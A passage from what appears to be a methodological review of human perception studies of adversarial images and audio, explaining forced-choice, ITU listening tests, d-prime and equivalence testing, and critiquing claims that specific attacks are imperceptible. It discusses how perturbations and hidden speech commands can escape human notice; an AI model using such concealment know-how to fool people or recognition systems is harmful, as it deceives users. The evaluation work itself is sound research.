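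| Task | What participants do | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Judge one item as altered or unaltered | Plausibility | Depends on how ready people are to say "altered" |
| Same–different | Compare two items and say whether they match | Imperceptibility | Depends on how ready people are to say "different" |
| Forced choice | Compare both versions and pick the altered one | Imperceptibility | Doesn't show whether either version would arouse suspicion by itself |
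| ABX | Compare A and B, then say which of them X repeats | Imperceptibility, when people don't know what to look or listen for | Puts a heavy load on memory |
| Rating | Score each item on a scale | Comparing several attacks | No score means "undetectable" |

Forced choice is a sensitive test because people have to pick an answer even when they have only a faint impression. If they can answer "no difference", many will. Suppose 100 people compare an altered picture with its original. Sixty say they see no difference, 35 correctly pick the altered version, and five pick the original. A paper could report that 60% of people saw no difference, even though 35 of the 40 who made a choice were right, which is far better than guessing. If the other 60 had been made to guess, about half would have been right, bringing the total to about 65 correct answers.

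### Preparing people and equipment

Participants who know that some items are altered will search for faults. That is appropriate when testing imperceptibility or plausibility. A test of whether a file is inconspicuous should instead give people an ordinary task, such as summarising a voice message, and only afterwards ask whether anything seemed odd. Once asked, people will know to look for faults, so each person can give only one such answer and the test needs many more people. A second group should do the same task with the unaltered file, since some people will report something odd even when nothing has been changed.

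A test of imperceptibility should let participants zoom in, replay a clip, and switch between versions as often as they like, but a test of what bystanders notice should play each sound only once.

Researchers have little control over participants' equipment in an online study. A browser may shrink a picture to fit a phone, which can blur fine grain, so researchers should show pictures at full size and record which device each person used. For sound, they can ask participants to wear headphones and set a comfortable volume before starting. Lepori and Firestone played cello music, asked participants which of six kinds of sound it was, and let only those who chose "music" continue. This confirmed that people could hear something, but not that their volume was high enough to reveal a faint hiss.

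People with colour-vision deficiency may miss changes in colour. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), the original plan for SCOOTER, therefore included a test with five images modelled on the dotted plates that opticians use. Participants then saw six pairs of pictures and had to find the altered picture in at least five pairs. Someone guessing every time would pass this second test about 11% of the time. The second test also removes people who are poor at spotting alterations, so the results describe fairly capable viewers rather than the general public.

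Attention checks should be obvious to anyone following the instructions. They should not depend on noticing the perturbation, because that would exclude the people who failed to notice it. Lepori and Firestone occasionally played a plain tone and told participants to click "Right" when they heard it. On average, 77% of participants in each experiment met all the inclusion criteria, which the researchers had published in advance, and the findings held even with everyone included.

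Unaltered items show how often people say "altered" by mistake. Fazlija and colleagues planned 50 unaltered pictures, 50 altered ones and six attention checks for each participant. The altered and unaltered items must differ only in the perturbation. If researchers compress only the unaltered pictures, for example, people may just be noticing the compression. Lepori and Firestone's backwards clips avoided this problem because they had the same length, loudness and frequencies as the forward ones.

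### The international standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standard methods for testing pictures and sound with people. Broadcasters use them to judge equipment and compression, and researchers can adapt them for adversarial media.

BT.500 covers television pictures. In one of its methods, viewers see the reference followed by the processed version and rate the damage on a five-point scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". In another, they see both versions without knowing which is which and rate the quality of each. BT.500 also sets out viewing conditions, such as screen brightness and room lighting, and recommends screening viewers for sharp eyesight and normal colour vision. Failing to pick out the altered version in a long series of forced choices is stronger evidence that a viewer can't see the change than a rating of "imperceptible",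 which is only the viewer's opinion.

BS.1116, or ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), is the most relevant standard for faint perturbations in sound. A listener can switch freely between three clips:

1. Clip A is always the reference, and the listener knows this.
2. One of B and C is an identical copy of the reference, called the hidden reference. The other is the altered clip. Neither the listener nor the person running the test knows which is which.
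3. The listener compares both with A and grades them from 5.0 (imperceptible) down to 1.0 (very annoying).
4. The researcher subtracts the hidden reference's grade from the altered clip's grade. A listener who gives the altered clip 4.6 and the hidden reference 5.0 has a difference of −0.4.

A listener who is guessing will mix up the two clips about half the time, so their differences will average close to zero. A clearly negative average shows that the listener can hear the change.

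ITU's test conditions are meant to help listeners hear faults. It calls for expert listeners who are trained beforehand on the faults they will hear, preferably in small groups that can discuss them. Switching between versions of a clip takes about 40 milliseconds, because people's memory for sound is unreliable over longer periods. The clips should be the ones most likely to expose a fault, such as speech with long pauses when the attack adds a steady hiss. Twenty listeners are often enough when conditions are tightly controlled, but ITU recommends more if the changes are nearly inaudible.

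The ITU accepts a finding of "no difference" only if researchers show that the test was sensitive enough to reveal one. They can do this by mixing in anchors, which here are clips with faults that experts are known to hear and untrained people are known to miss. If every listener identifies the anchors but not the altered clips, that is good evidence that the change is inaudible. If listeners miss the anchors too, the researchers have to repeat the test. A study of an attack could use somewhat stronger versions of the same perturbation as anchors.

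If expert listeners can't hear a perturbation in a BS.1116 test, a user listening to a voice message is very unlikely to. If the experts do hear it, that doesn't show that ordinary users would, because ITU intends the results to apply to expert listeners and not to the public.

### Why a good MUSHRA score isn't enough

Many audio papers instead use MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". It is defined in ITU's standard BS.1534, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners get a labelled reference and up to 12 unlabelled versions of the same clip. These include a hidden copy of the reference and two muffled copies called anchors, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other without those above 7 kHz. Listeners rate every version from 0 to 100 on the quality scale that BT.500 also uses, where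 80 to 100 is "excellent".

In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate quality, and they can hear a fault without minding it much. If everyone hears a faint hiss in the altered clip and gives it 92, but gives the hidden reference 100, the altered clip scores "excellent" even though every listener could tell it from the original. The muffled anchors may also make a hiss seem minor by comparison.

ITU designed the method for medium and large faults, which listeners detect easily but may find hard to rank. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are above 80, ITU warns that the test may be invalid, perhaps because the listeners were untrained or the clips were too easy for the system. An imperceptible attack should score above 80, so this is the wrong test for a claim of imperceptibility.

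The standard anchors also work poorly for some recordings. Speech sampled 16,000 times per second contains no frequencies above 8 kHz, so the 7 kHz anchor removes only the top eighth of the range and may sound almost normal. ITU excludes listeners who score this anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the clips. But if over a quarter of the panel score it that high on one clip, the clip may be the reason, and ITU advises against excluding listeners based on that clip.

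MUSHRA is more useful for showing that an attack is audible. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a speech recognition system that ignores sounds people cannot hear, so that an attacker has to use audible ones. They then ran a MUSHRA test of attacks on the system with 355 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They replaced the muffled anchors with one at least 6 dB noisier than any adversarial clip, and excluded anyone who could not tell it from the reference. This check was reasonable for their purpose, but passing it does not show that a person would hear a much fainter perturbation.

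### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

The share of altered items that people call "clean" depends on how well they can detect the change and also on how suspicious they are. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates the two, but it requires unaltered controls. A hit is an altered item that a participant calls altered, and a false alarm is an unaltered item that a participant calls altered. Then

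d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. If people cannot tell the two kinds of item apart, the hit and false-alarm rates are equal and d′ is 0.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, report that listeners called 82% of original clips clean, but only 36% of the clips with perturbations shaped by a model of hearing. The hit rate is therefore 64% and the false-alarm rate is 18%:

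d′ = z(0.64) − z(0.18) = 0.358 − (−0.915) ≈ 1.27

Dividing d′ by √2 and converting the result back to a proportion predicts the score in a two-way forced choice. The √2 accounts for the variability of both items being compared. Here 1.27/√2 is 0.90, which corresponds to about 82% correct. When Ettenhofer and colleagues asked the same people to pick the original from a pair, 80% of the answers were correct, close to the prediction.

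The next table shows what would happen if only the listeners' readiness to say "altered" changed, while their hearing and the clips stayed the same.

| Listeners | Originals called clean | Altered clips called clean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about saying "altered" | 95% | 64% | 1.27 |
| As in the study | 82% | 36% | 1.27 |
| Quick to say "altered" | 60% | 15% | 1.27 |

A paper that tested only cautious listeners and left out the original clips could report that 64% of its attacks sounded clean. Another paper could report 15% for the same attacks. Neither figure is very informative without the false-alarm rate, which is how often listeners say an original clip has been altered.

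The task affects the score too. With a d′ of 1.27, people who favour neither answer would get about 74% right in a yes/no test, 82% in a forced choice and 65% in an ABX test. Lepori and Firestone's scores of 70.6% for choosing between two clips and 62.2% for judging one at a time correspond to d′ values of about 0.77 and 0.62, so much of the gap between the scores comes from the format of the test. When the researchers repeated the forced-choice experiment, the score was 63.8%, or a d′ of 0.50.

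These calculations assume that people's impressions follow a bell curve and vary equally for altered and unaltered items. They also use pooled answers, which can distort d′ if people differ in how suspicious they are. If half the listeners behaved as in the first row of the table and half as in the last, each would have a d′ of 1.27, but pooling their answers would give 1.01. Averaging each person's d′ is better if everyone has given enough answers. The d′ from Ettenhofer and colleagues' study is also imprecise because each percentage is based on about 50 answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.8, which corresponds to forced-choice scores of 70% to 90%.

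### When people seem not to notice

Suppose people give 28 correct answers out of 50, or 56%, in a forced-choice test. If they were only guessing, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 48% of the time. The difference from guessing is not statistically significant, and a researcher might conclude that people cannot detect the perturbation.

The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from 42% to 69%. If the true score were 69%, people could be detecting the change in 38% of trials and guessing in the rest. The test was too small to establish whether people noticed the change. If the true score were 60%, a test with 50 answers would still fail about three times out of four to distinguish it from guessing.

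Small studies sometimes report that nobody noticed anything. If there were no detections in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true detection rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of no detections at a true rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. If none of 20 people notices an attack, as many as 15% of people might still notice it. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 300 people with no detections.

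Researchers who want to show that a change is undetectable need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they state a margin, the largest departure from guessing that they would treat as negligible. In a forced choice, this might be 5 percentage points either side of 50%. People would score 55% if they detected the change in 10% of trials and guessed in the others. The researchers then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the score. If all of it lies between 45% and 55%, the result passes at the usual 5% significance level.

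| Correct answers | Significantly different from guessing? | 90% confidence interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 50 | No | 44–67% | No |
| 510 of 1,000 | No | 48–54% | Yes |

Only the second result supports a claim that people cannot tell the versions apart. If people are guessing, a study needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing with this margin. With a margin of 10 points, it needs about 215. The right margin depends on the attack. A small chance of detection may not matter to someone who sends one file to one victim, but an attacker who plays a sound to thousands of people has to expect some of them to notice.

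### Many answers from few people

The 1,000 answers in the table have to be independent, but researchers usually collect many from each person. Someone with sharp hearing or good headphones will tend to be right repeatedly, so a second answer from that person adds less information than an answer from someone new.

If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is r, the usual correction divides the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Suppose the 1,000 answers came from 20 people who gave 50 each, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 5.9, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 170 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to 45–57%, and the result no longer passes the equivalence test. If everyone were guessing, their answers would be independent, but the researchers can't assume that everyone is guessing when that is what they are trying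 to prove.

The 3/n rule has the same problem when n counts clips instead of people. If five people each hear 20 clips and notice nothing, setting n to 100 gives an upper limit of 3%, but the study sampled only five people. The rule is a poor approximation for a sample that small, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of the population who would have noticed.

An average can also hide a few people who notice every time. A forced-choice score of 55% might mean that everyone detects the change in a tenth of trials, or that one person in ten always detects it and the rest never do. The second possibility matters much more if the attack has to go unnoticed by everyone in a group. A paper should therefore show how scores vary between people and between clips or pictures, and its analysis should allow for both kinds of variation. Hundreds of answers about six clips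 are evidence about only those six.

In a study by Eisenhofer and colleagues, each of 355 participants rated 36 clips, and the main analysis treated all 12,780 ratings as independent. A follow-up analysis adjusted for related answers and reached the same conclusion. The adjustment hardly mattered because the difference between the clips was so large, but it could reverse the result in a study of barely audible changes.

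### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows in a paper | What it does to the result |
|---|---|---|
| An easy "both look clean" option | The choices include "same" or "can't tell", with no results for pairs that really are identical | People with a faint impression opt out, so detection looks rarer |
| Comparison only with a cruder attack | People rank several attacks, with no unaltered item among them | The best attack may still be obvious |
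| Selected samples | A handful of "representative" examples, with no rule for choosing them | The paper may have tested only its cleanest results |
| Participants from the authors' laboratory | The paper describes them as colleagues, students or "volunteers", or says nothing about recruitment | They may recognise the attack or want it to succeed |
| No unaltered controls | The only figure is the share of altered items called clean | Nobody can separate sensitivity from suspicion |
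| Treating "not significant" as "no difference" | A p-value with no confidence interval or margin | A small study looks like proof |
| Counting answers as if they were people | Thousands of answers from a few dozen participants, with no adjustment | The result looks more precise than it is |

Some of these faults can push a result in either direction. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose the clips on which the attack on their strongest system had added the least noise, and they said so. This made it harder for them to show that people could hear the attack, which was their aim. The same choice would help a paper that claimed its attack was inaudible. Ettenhofer and colleagues recruited coworkers and friends, who may have been more familiar with adversarial audio than most people and therefore better at detecting it. Listeners on an expert panel like the one in BS.1116 have the same advantage,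 but researchers choose them for it and check that they have it.

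## What viewers notice in adversarial images

In most viewer studies of adversarial images, participants are told that some of the pictures have been altered and try to identify them. Because they are looking for changes, they notice more than a distracted user would. Detection rates still range from 4% to nearly 95%, partly because the questions differ between studies.

### Detection at different budgets

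In papers on image classifiers, an attack can typically change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Redgrave and Czajka tested whether people can see changes of that size and smaller. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each person 50 photographs of birds, either unaltered or altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. Participants first saw an unaltered example next to one altered by 8 levels, then a second pair with a change of only 1 level, so they knew some changes would be hard to see.

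The table shows their answers alongside the results of a separate test of two image classifiers on the same collection of bird photographs. One classifier was trained normally, and the other was trained to resist attacks.

| Largest change to any value | What viewers noticed | Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | Accuracy of the resistant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 53% |
| 1 level | Almost always missed | 0.15% | 44% |
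| 2 levels | Detected poorly | 0% | 35% |
| 4 levels | Detected by a majority | 0% | 21% |
| 8 levels | Detected over 80% of the time | 0% | 6% |

How visible an attack has to be depends on the model as well as the viewer. An attacker with full access to an ordinary classifier can ruin its accuracy without a visible change, since a single level is enough. The resistant classifier still gets 44% of the pictures right at that level, and bringing it down to 6% takes a change that most warned viewers notice.

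The detection rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. A hit rate of 80% would mean a d′ of about 2.1 if people called 10% of the clean photographs altered, but about 0.8 if they called half of them altered. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but don't state it in their text. It was probably low, because people rarely called photographs with changes of 1 level altered, and they are unlikely to have been much more suspicious of clean ones.

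The study's design probably made detection easier than it would be for someone who sees a single picture. Each participant saw ten birds in all five versions, so anyone who remembered a cleaner version could use it as a partial reference for comparison. Photographs of birds also often have smooth, out-of-focus backgrounds, where grain is easy to see.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8 levels may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that fainter ones are more dangerous when a human operator could spot a problem. That is reasonable if the operator checks pictures for tampering, but the survey doesn't show how many people would notice 8 levels of grain while trying to identify the bird.

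### Comparing a picture with its original

In a 2020 study that found that texture helps to hide a perturbation, Göpfert and colleagues paired each of 80 original photographs with an identical copy, with a version altered by an ordinary attack, and with a version altered only in its busier areas. Each of the 35 participants judged all 240 pairs as "identical" or "different". The attacks had to make the classifier at least 99% certain of a wrong label, which generally takes more distortion than just causing a mistake.

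The paper reports that people did not perceive the texture-hidden attacks as different from the originals. Part of its evidence is that participants called these pairs identical more than half the time, and it treats half as the rate expected from guessing. But a person who sees no difference in this task will answer "identical" nearly every time instead of choosing at random, as participants did when the two pictures were the same.

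The texture-hidden pairs should therefore be compared with the identical pairs. Göpfert and colleagues also made this comparison and found that people called the texture-hidden pairs identical significantly less often. So the study is good evidence that texture makes an attack harder to see, but it contradicts the claim that the attack is imperceptible. Elsewhere, the paper calls the perturbation "barely perceptible", which fits the results better.

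Dutta and Zhang tested whether people notice their adversarial patch, which they designed to blend into the picture. They recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of pictures, each pair an original and an altered version. Ten pairs used the new patch, and ten used an older kind that can change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Participants correctly picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of pairs with the new patch and 94.5% with the older one.

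The new patches are much less noticeable than the old ones, and the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Yet there is no limit on how far the new patches may change a pixel's value, so this is another case where a budget is a poor guide to what people see.

The 4.2% doesn't show that people couldn't tell the new patches from the originals. Participants could answer that the left picture was altered, the right one was, both looked altered, or both looked clean. People who chose "both look clean" may have noticed nothing, or may have had a faint impression they didn't trust.

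The reported 4.2% is consistent with different scores on a test that forces viewers to pick a side. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who did not answer correctly chose "both look clean". If those people had been forced to pick a side and had guessed, the total score would have been about 52%. If a faint impression had led them to the correct side 70% of the time, the total would have been about 71%.

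The older patches may also have affected the answers, because after several pairs with an obvious noisy square, a participant might start looking for similar squares and miss anything subtler. The study had no pairs in which both pictures were clean, so it doesn't show how often people would have reported a patch that wasn't there.

Despite these faults, the result makes it likely that an ordinary user without the original would miss the new patch, at least in pictures like the ones tested. The participants rarely reported it, even though they knew about adversarial examples, had the original in front of them and were looking for alterations. To claim that the patch is imperceptible, researchers would need to run the same test without the two "both" options.

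### Do attacks without a pixel limit pass as real photographs?

Some attacks do not limit how much each pixel can change. They may recolour a wall or redraw a background, and their developers have often claimed that people will not notice because the result looks natural. In 2024, Fazlija and colleagues planned to test such claims by recruiting 690 people on Prolific for each of three attacks. After checks of colour vision and comprehension, participants would rate 106 pictures on a slider from −100 (certain the picture was unmodified) to +100 (certain it was modified).

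The full study, *SCOOTER*, tested twice as many attacks with fewer participants. Its 346 participants used a five-point scale instead of the slider, and the scale ran in the opposite direction, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Between 50 and 74 people rated the pictures from each attack. The researchers chose 50 after drawing millions of random subsets of the early participants and finding that the average ratings hardly changed.

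The screening removed 33 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment. Seventeen failed the colour test, although Prolific had invited only people who said they were not colour-blind, and another 16 failed the comprehension check. Across the experiments, many of those who failed the colour test had not selected "I don't see a digit" for a plate without one, which suggests that some were inattentive rather than colour-blind.

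The researchers later tested a seventh attack on another 50 people. The table shows the average ratings for all seven attacks and how often each one fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool and the two attacks above it change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, a kind of image generator.

| Attack | Typical change | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap | Fooled the classifier |
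|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts the colours of the whole picture | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Adds distinct patches of colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours large areas | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Alters background edges and smooths textures | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and deforms the background | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
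| ACA | Redraws the whole picture | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Aims to fool models it has no access to | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 4% |

*SCOOTER* counts an attack as imperceptible if an equivalence test shows that the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. All seven attacks failed, and imprecise results don't explain why. Even the smallest gap was five times the margin, and the p-values are so close to 1 that the same data would strongly support the conclusion that each gap is larger than 0.2.

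Participants in *SCOOTER* had no original to compare against, so the test is closer to one of plausibility than of imperceptibility. It is also demanding, because the instructions told people to count unusual colouring and social media filters as modifications. A recoloured holiday photograph could therefore fail even though a user who received it would assume a friend had applied a filter.

The choice of classifier probably also made the attacks more conspicuous. The researchers used one trained to resist small perturbations, which may have required heavier changes to the images than an ordinary model would. They noticed that some of the attacks look less conspicuous in the papers that introduced them, and suggest that the resistant classifier or a favourable choice of examples in those papers could explain the difference.

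The averages also don't show how much the pictures differed. The typical picture from the two best attacks didn't pass as real, but a rating of −0.52 is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", so some pictures may well have passed. An attacker who needs only one picture can generate many and send the most convincing.

*SCOOTER*'s figures suggest a trade-off between how often an attack fools the classifier and how real its pictures look, although the paper states that the two do not correlate. Across its seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and the average rating of the altered pictures is about −0.9. The attack that fooled the classifier most often looked the least real, and the two that looked most real hardly ever worked. Seven quite different attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but a trade-off like this could easily go unnoticed in a paper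 that reports its success rate from one set of pictures and its realism from another.

The real photographs came from the same pool in every experiment, but their average rating fell from 1.03 alongside the most garish attack to 0.49 alongside one of the subtlest. When the altered pictures were harder to spot, people became less sure about the real ones. They also spent about 8 seconds per picture on AdvPP and ACA, instead of 6. The share of altered pictures that people accept as real therefore depends on what else they see in the study, which is another reason to report the results for unaltered pictures.

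The researchers also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a substitute for viewers. It could rate about 3,000 pictures for under $5, while a study with people cost roughly £215. GPT-4o flagged 95% of the Natural Color Fool pictures but only 29% of those from AdvPP, which people on average judged to be modified. It caught obvious alterations but missed many subtle ones, where a test is most needed. A picture that passes such a model's check may still look wrong to people.

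### Influence without notice

A perturbation might also affect what people think a picture shows, whether or not they notice it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 38 people. Participants saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random black and white patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

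In one part of the experiment, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered so that classifiers would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation had no effect on people, they would choose the label the attacker intended half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage.

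In the other part, one label was correct. Participants made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones, but any noise might cause that when people have so little time. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included a control in which they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation had almost the same amount and texture of noise but no longer matched the objects in the picture, and it hardly ever fooled the classifiers. People still did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes.

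The effect was too small or inconsistent to show up in everyone. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, but only 22 were less accurate on altered pictures than on the upside-down control. The paper's main comparison pools the answers, and participants completed between 140 and 950 trials each, so some people counted for much more than others.

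Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made their perturbations large enough to notice on the screen, up to 32 levels, or 40 when neither label was right. They never asked participants whether the pictures looked altered, so the study is not evidence that people can be influenced by changes they don't see. They report that people with unlimited time generally still recognise the original object.

Veerabadran and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that adversarial perturbations can shift people's choices above chance even without a tight time limit, so the effect doesn't require very brief viewing. But people whose choices shift may still report nothing odd, because choosing and reporting need different amounts of evidence.

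Even a tiny impression can decide a forced choice between two options that otherwise seem equally good. To report that a picture looks odd, a person needs an impression that stands out from the small irregularities of ordinary photographs. Suppose that impressions vary between viewings along a bell curve centered on zero, and that a perturbation moves the average up by a tenth of a standard deviation. If people choose the attacker's label whenever the impression is above zero, the share who choose it rises from 50% to 54%. If they call a picture odd only when the impression is more than two standard deviations above zero, the share who do so rises from 2.3% to 2.9%.

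With 1,000 independent answers to each question, a researcher could distinguish 54% from guessing but could not reliably distinguish 2.9% from 2.3%. The researcher would then correctly conclude both that the perturbation influenced people's choices and that they reported nothing odd.

The example assumes that both answers depend on the same impression, which may not be true. A perturbation could make a cat look slightly more like a dog without making the picture look altered. Asking people whether it looks altered would then miss the effect, however many people took part. Researchers who want to know whether a change affects viewers at all need to ask about the picture's content as well as about tampering.

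An above-chance influence disproves the claim that a perturbation has no effect on human vision. It gives little evidence about whether a user would become suspicious, which is what matters for concealment. It also doesn't show that people would misread the picture in everyday life, where they can look for longer and are not limited to two labels. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem less trustworthy, but they did not test this.

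### Why the results differ

| Study | Did viewers have the original? | Answers available | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | No, but they saw other versions of the same bird | Altered or unaltered | Plausibility |
| Göpfert and colleagues | Yes, for five seconds | Identical or different | Imperceptibility |
| Dutta and Zhang | Yes | Left altered, right altered, both clean or both altered | Whether people report a change, not whether they can detect it |
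| *SCOOTER* | No | Five points from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" | Plausibility |
| Elsayed and colleagues | No | Which of two objects the picture shows | Influence, not notice |

Dutta and Zhang found the lowest detection rate, even though their participants had the original image and knew what adversarial examples were. People in the bird survey had neither advantage and still caught most changes of 8 levels. The most likely reasons are that Dutta and Zhang placed their patches where changes are hard to see, and that their participants could answer "both look clean" when unsure. Their study can't separate the two effects.

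Where the change falls in an image seems to matter more than whether viewers have the original to compare. Göpfert and colleagues found a large difference between two attacks using the same photographs, viewers and task, so texture is the only plausible explanation. In *SCOOTER*, people didn't need the original because many attacks produced colours or shapes that looked wrong by themselves.

In these studies, people missed some effective attacks and noticed others, so the results don't justify a claim about adversarial images in general. None of the studies establishes that an attack is imperceptible. Changes of 1 level are the best candidates, but the bird survey did not include a direct comparison with the original or an equivalence test.

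None of the studies tested whether an attack is inconspicuous, because every study that asked about alterations told people to look for them. A busy user would probably notice alterations less often, but these experiments don't show how much less often.

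## What listeners notice in adversarial audio

A listener can understand every word of an altered recording and still hear that something is wrong with it. The results of a listening study depend heavily on whether researchers ask people to write down the words, judge the sound or compare two versions. Researchers sometimes cite a transcription test as evidence that nobody heard the perturbation, but the test only measures whether people understood the words.

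### Can people make out the words?

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) hid commands in speech, music and birdsong, using a masking threshold to keep the perturbations faint. For their transcription test, 22 people sat in a soundproofed room with headphones and typed the words they heard. They could replay the clips as often as they wanted. Each person heard nine original clips, nine altered clips and three "difference signals", which contained only the perturbation.

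The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the altered ones, so the perturbation didn't make the speech harder to follow. The listeners were not native English speakers and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which probably explains most of the errors.

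Schönherr and colleagues also compared what people typed with the hidden commands, and got a word error rate far above 100%. The high rate is less conclusive than it sounds, because it doesn't show that listeners heard none of the command. Suppose the spoken sentence has ten words and the hidden command has four, none of them in the sentence. Someone who types the spoken sentence perfectly has four wrong words and six extra ones, and ten errors against a four-word command is an error rate of 250%. That person could still have heard part of the command and left it out, because the task was to transcribe the clip.

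The difference signals are better evidence. Nobody recognised any speech in them, even though there was no carrier to mask it. In the full clips, the only words people typed from the hidden commands were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the spoken sentences. The commands were therefore unintelligible, at least to these listeners, though native speakers might have done slightly better.

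None of this shows that people heard nothing, since a participant who noticed crackling behind the words had no reason to type it.

In the second part of the study, thirty people rated the quality of clips in a MUSHRA test, and the researchers discarded the answers of three who failed the standard checks. The test used nine sets of clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners nearly always gave the original 100 points and usually rated the altered versions lower. Versions shaped by the masking threshold scored significantly higher than versions made without it, but they often scored above 80 and close to the original in only one set, a recording of birds.

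Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would not normally have the original for comparison. That is a fair reason to think the attack could go unnoticed, although this test can't show whether it would. But the argument doesn't support their statement that some altered clips are impossible to distinguish from the originals, since most of the ratings suggest that listeners could tell them apart.

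### A phone call with missing sound

The attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* removes quiet components of speech instead of adding noise. The abstract reports "no statistically significant difference between human perception of regular and perturbed audio". The paper presents its Mechanical Turk study as evidence that the changes are imperceptible.

Participants received an automated phone call, listened to a recorded conversation of about a minute, and transcribed it. The researchers didn't tell them that parts of the conversation had been altered. Of the 89 people recruited, 23 didn't finish and five took part twice, which left 61. The researchers never asked participants whether anything sounded strange, so this was another test of comprehension.

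Average accuracy was 0.98 for the unaltered speech and 0.90 for the altered speech, with a p-value of 0.024. The difference counted as "not significant" because the researchers had set their threshold at 0.01 when they calculated how many people to recruit. A strict threshold is a sensible precaution when researchers want to show a difference, but it makes it easier to claim that there is none.

The reported statistics allow a closer look. They match a result in which five people got the unaltered speech right and the altered speech wrong, nobody did the reverse, and one person got both wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy then runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.06. The study therefore leaves open whether the attack makes speech slightly harder to understand, and it certainly doesn't establish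 that altered and unaltered speech are equivalent. (A table in the paper gives slightly different counts, with all the loss in the male speaker's voice.)

This matters less for the attack's intended use, hiding private calls from automatic transcription, because most participants understood the altered speech over a real phone line. The study's question suited that purpose, but it was a mistake to describe the answer as a finding about perception in general.

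### Does the recording sound clean?

Ettenhofer and colleagues asked 25 coworkers and friends about both words and noise. Their baseline attack limits the perturbation's overall size (its L2 norm), and a second version uses a masking threshold instead. They also made a variant of each meant to survive playback in a room, testing the perturbation against simulated echoes as they calculated it.

The table shows the listeners' answers and each attack's average SNR. The d′ values, which measure how well people could tell altered clips from originals, are calculated from the "called clean" column.

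| Version | SNR | Called clean | d′ | Called identical to the original | Average quality rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | – | 90% | – |
| Size limit | 22.7 dB | 14% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.58 |
| Masking threshold | 7.1 dB | 36% | 1.3 | 44% | 1.18 |
| Size limit, built for rooms | 15.6 dB | 2% | 3.0 | Not asked | 3.68 |
| Masking threshold, built for rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 2.5 | 0% | 2.56 |

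People called clips made with the masking threshold clean more than twice as often as clips made without it, and ranked them best for quality, even though their perturbation was far larger. The SNR fell from 22.7 to 7.1 dB, which means about 37 times as much perturbation power for the same carrier. The paper's abstract says that the masking-based attacks improved the SNR, but its results show that they lowered it.

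The paper also reports that 44% of participants could not tell the masked version from the original. That figure is actually a share of answers, two from each participant, and should be compared with the 90% rate for that answer when the clips were the same.

In the forced choice, people picked the original 80% of the time for both the masked version and the baseline, although nobody had called a baseline clip identical to its original. So people could hear a difference between two clips without knowing which had been altered. Some of the originals probably had faults, since people said they weren't clean in 18% of answers. The forced choice also came later in the survey, after people had heard examples of the attacks. The audio player displayed a small picture of each waveform, which might have revealed some of the altered clips.

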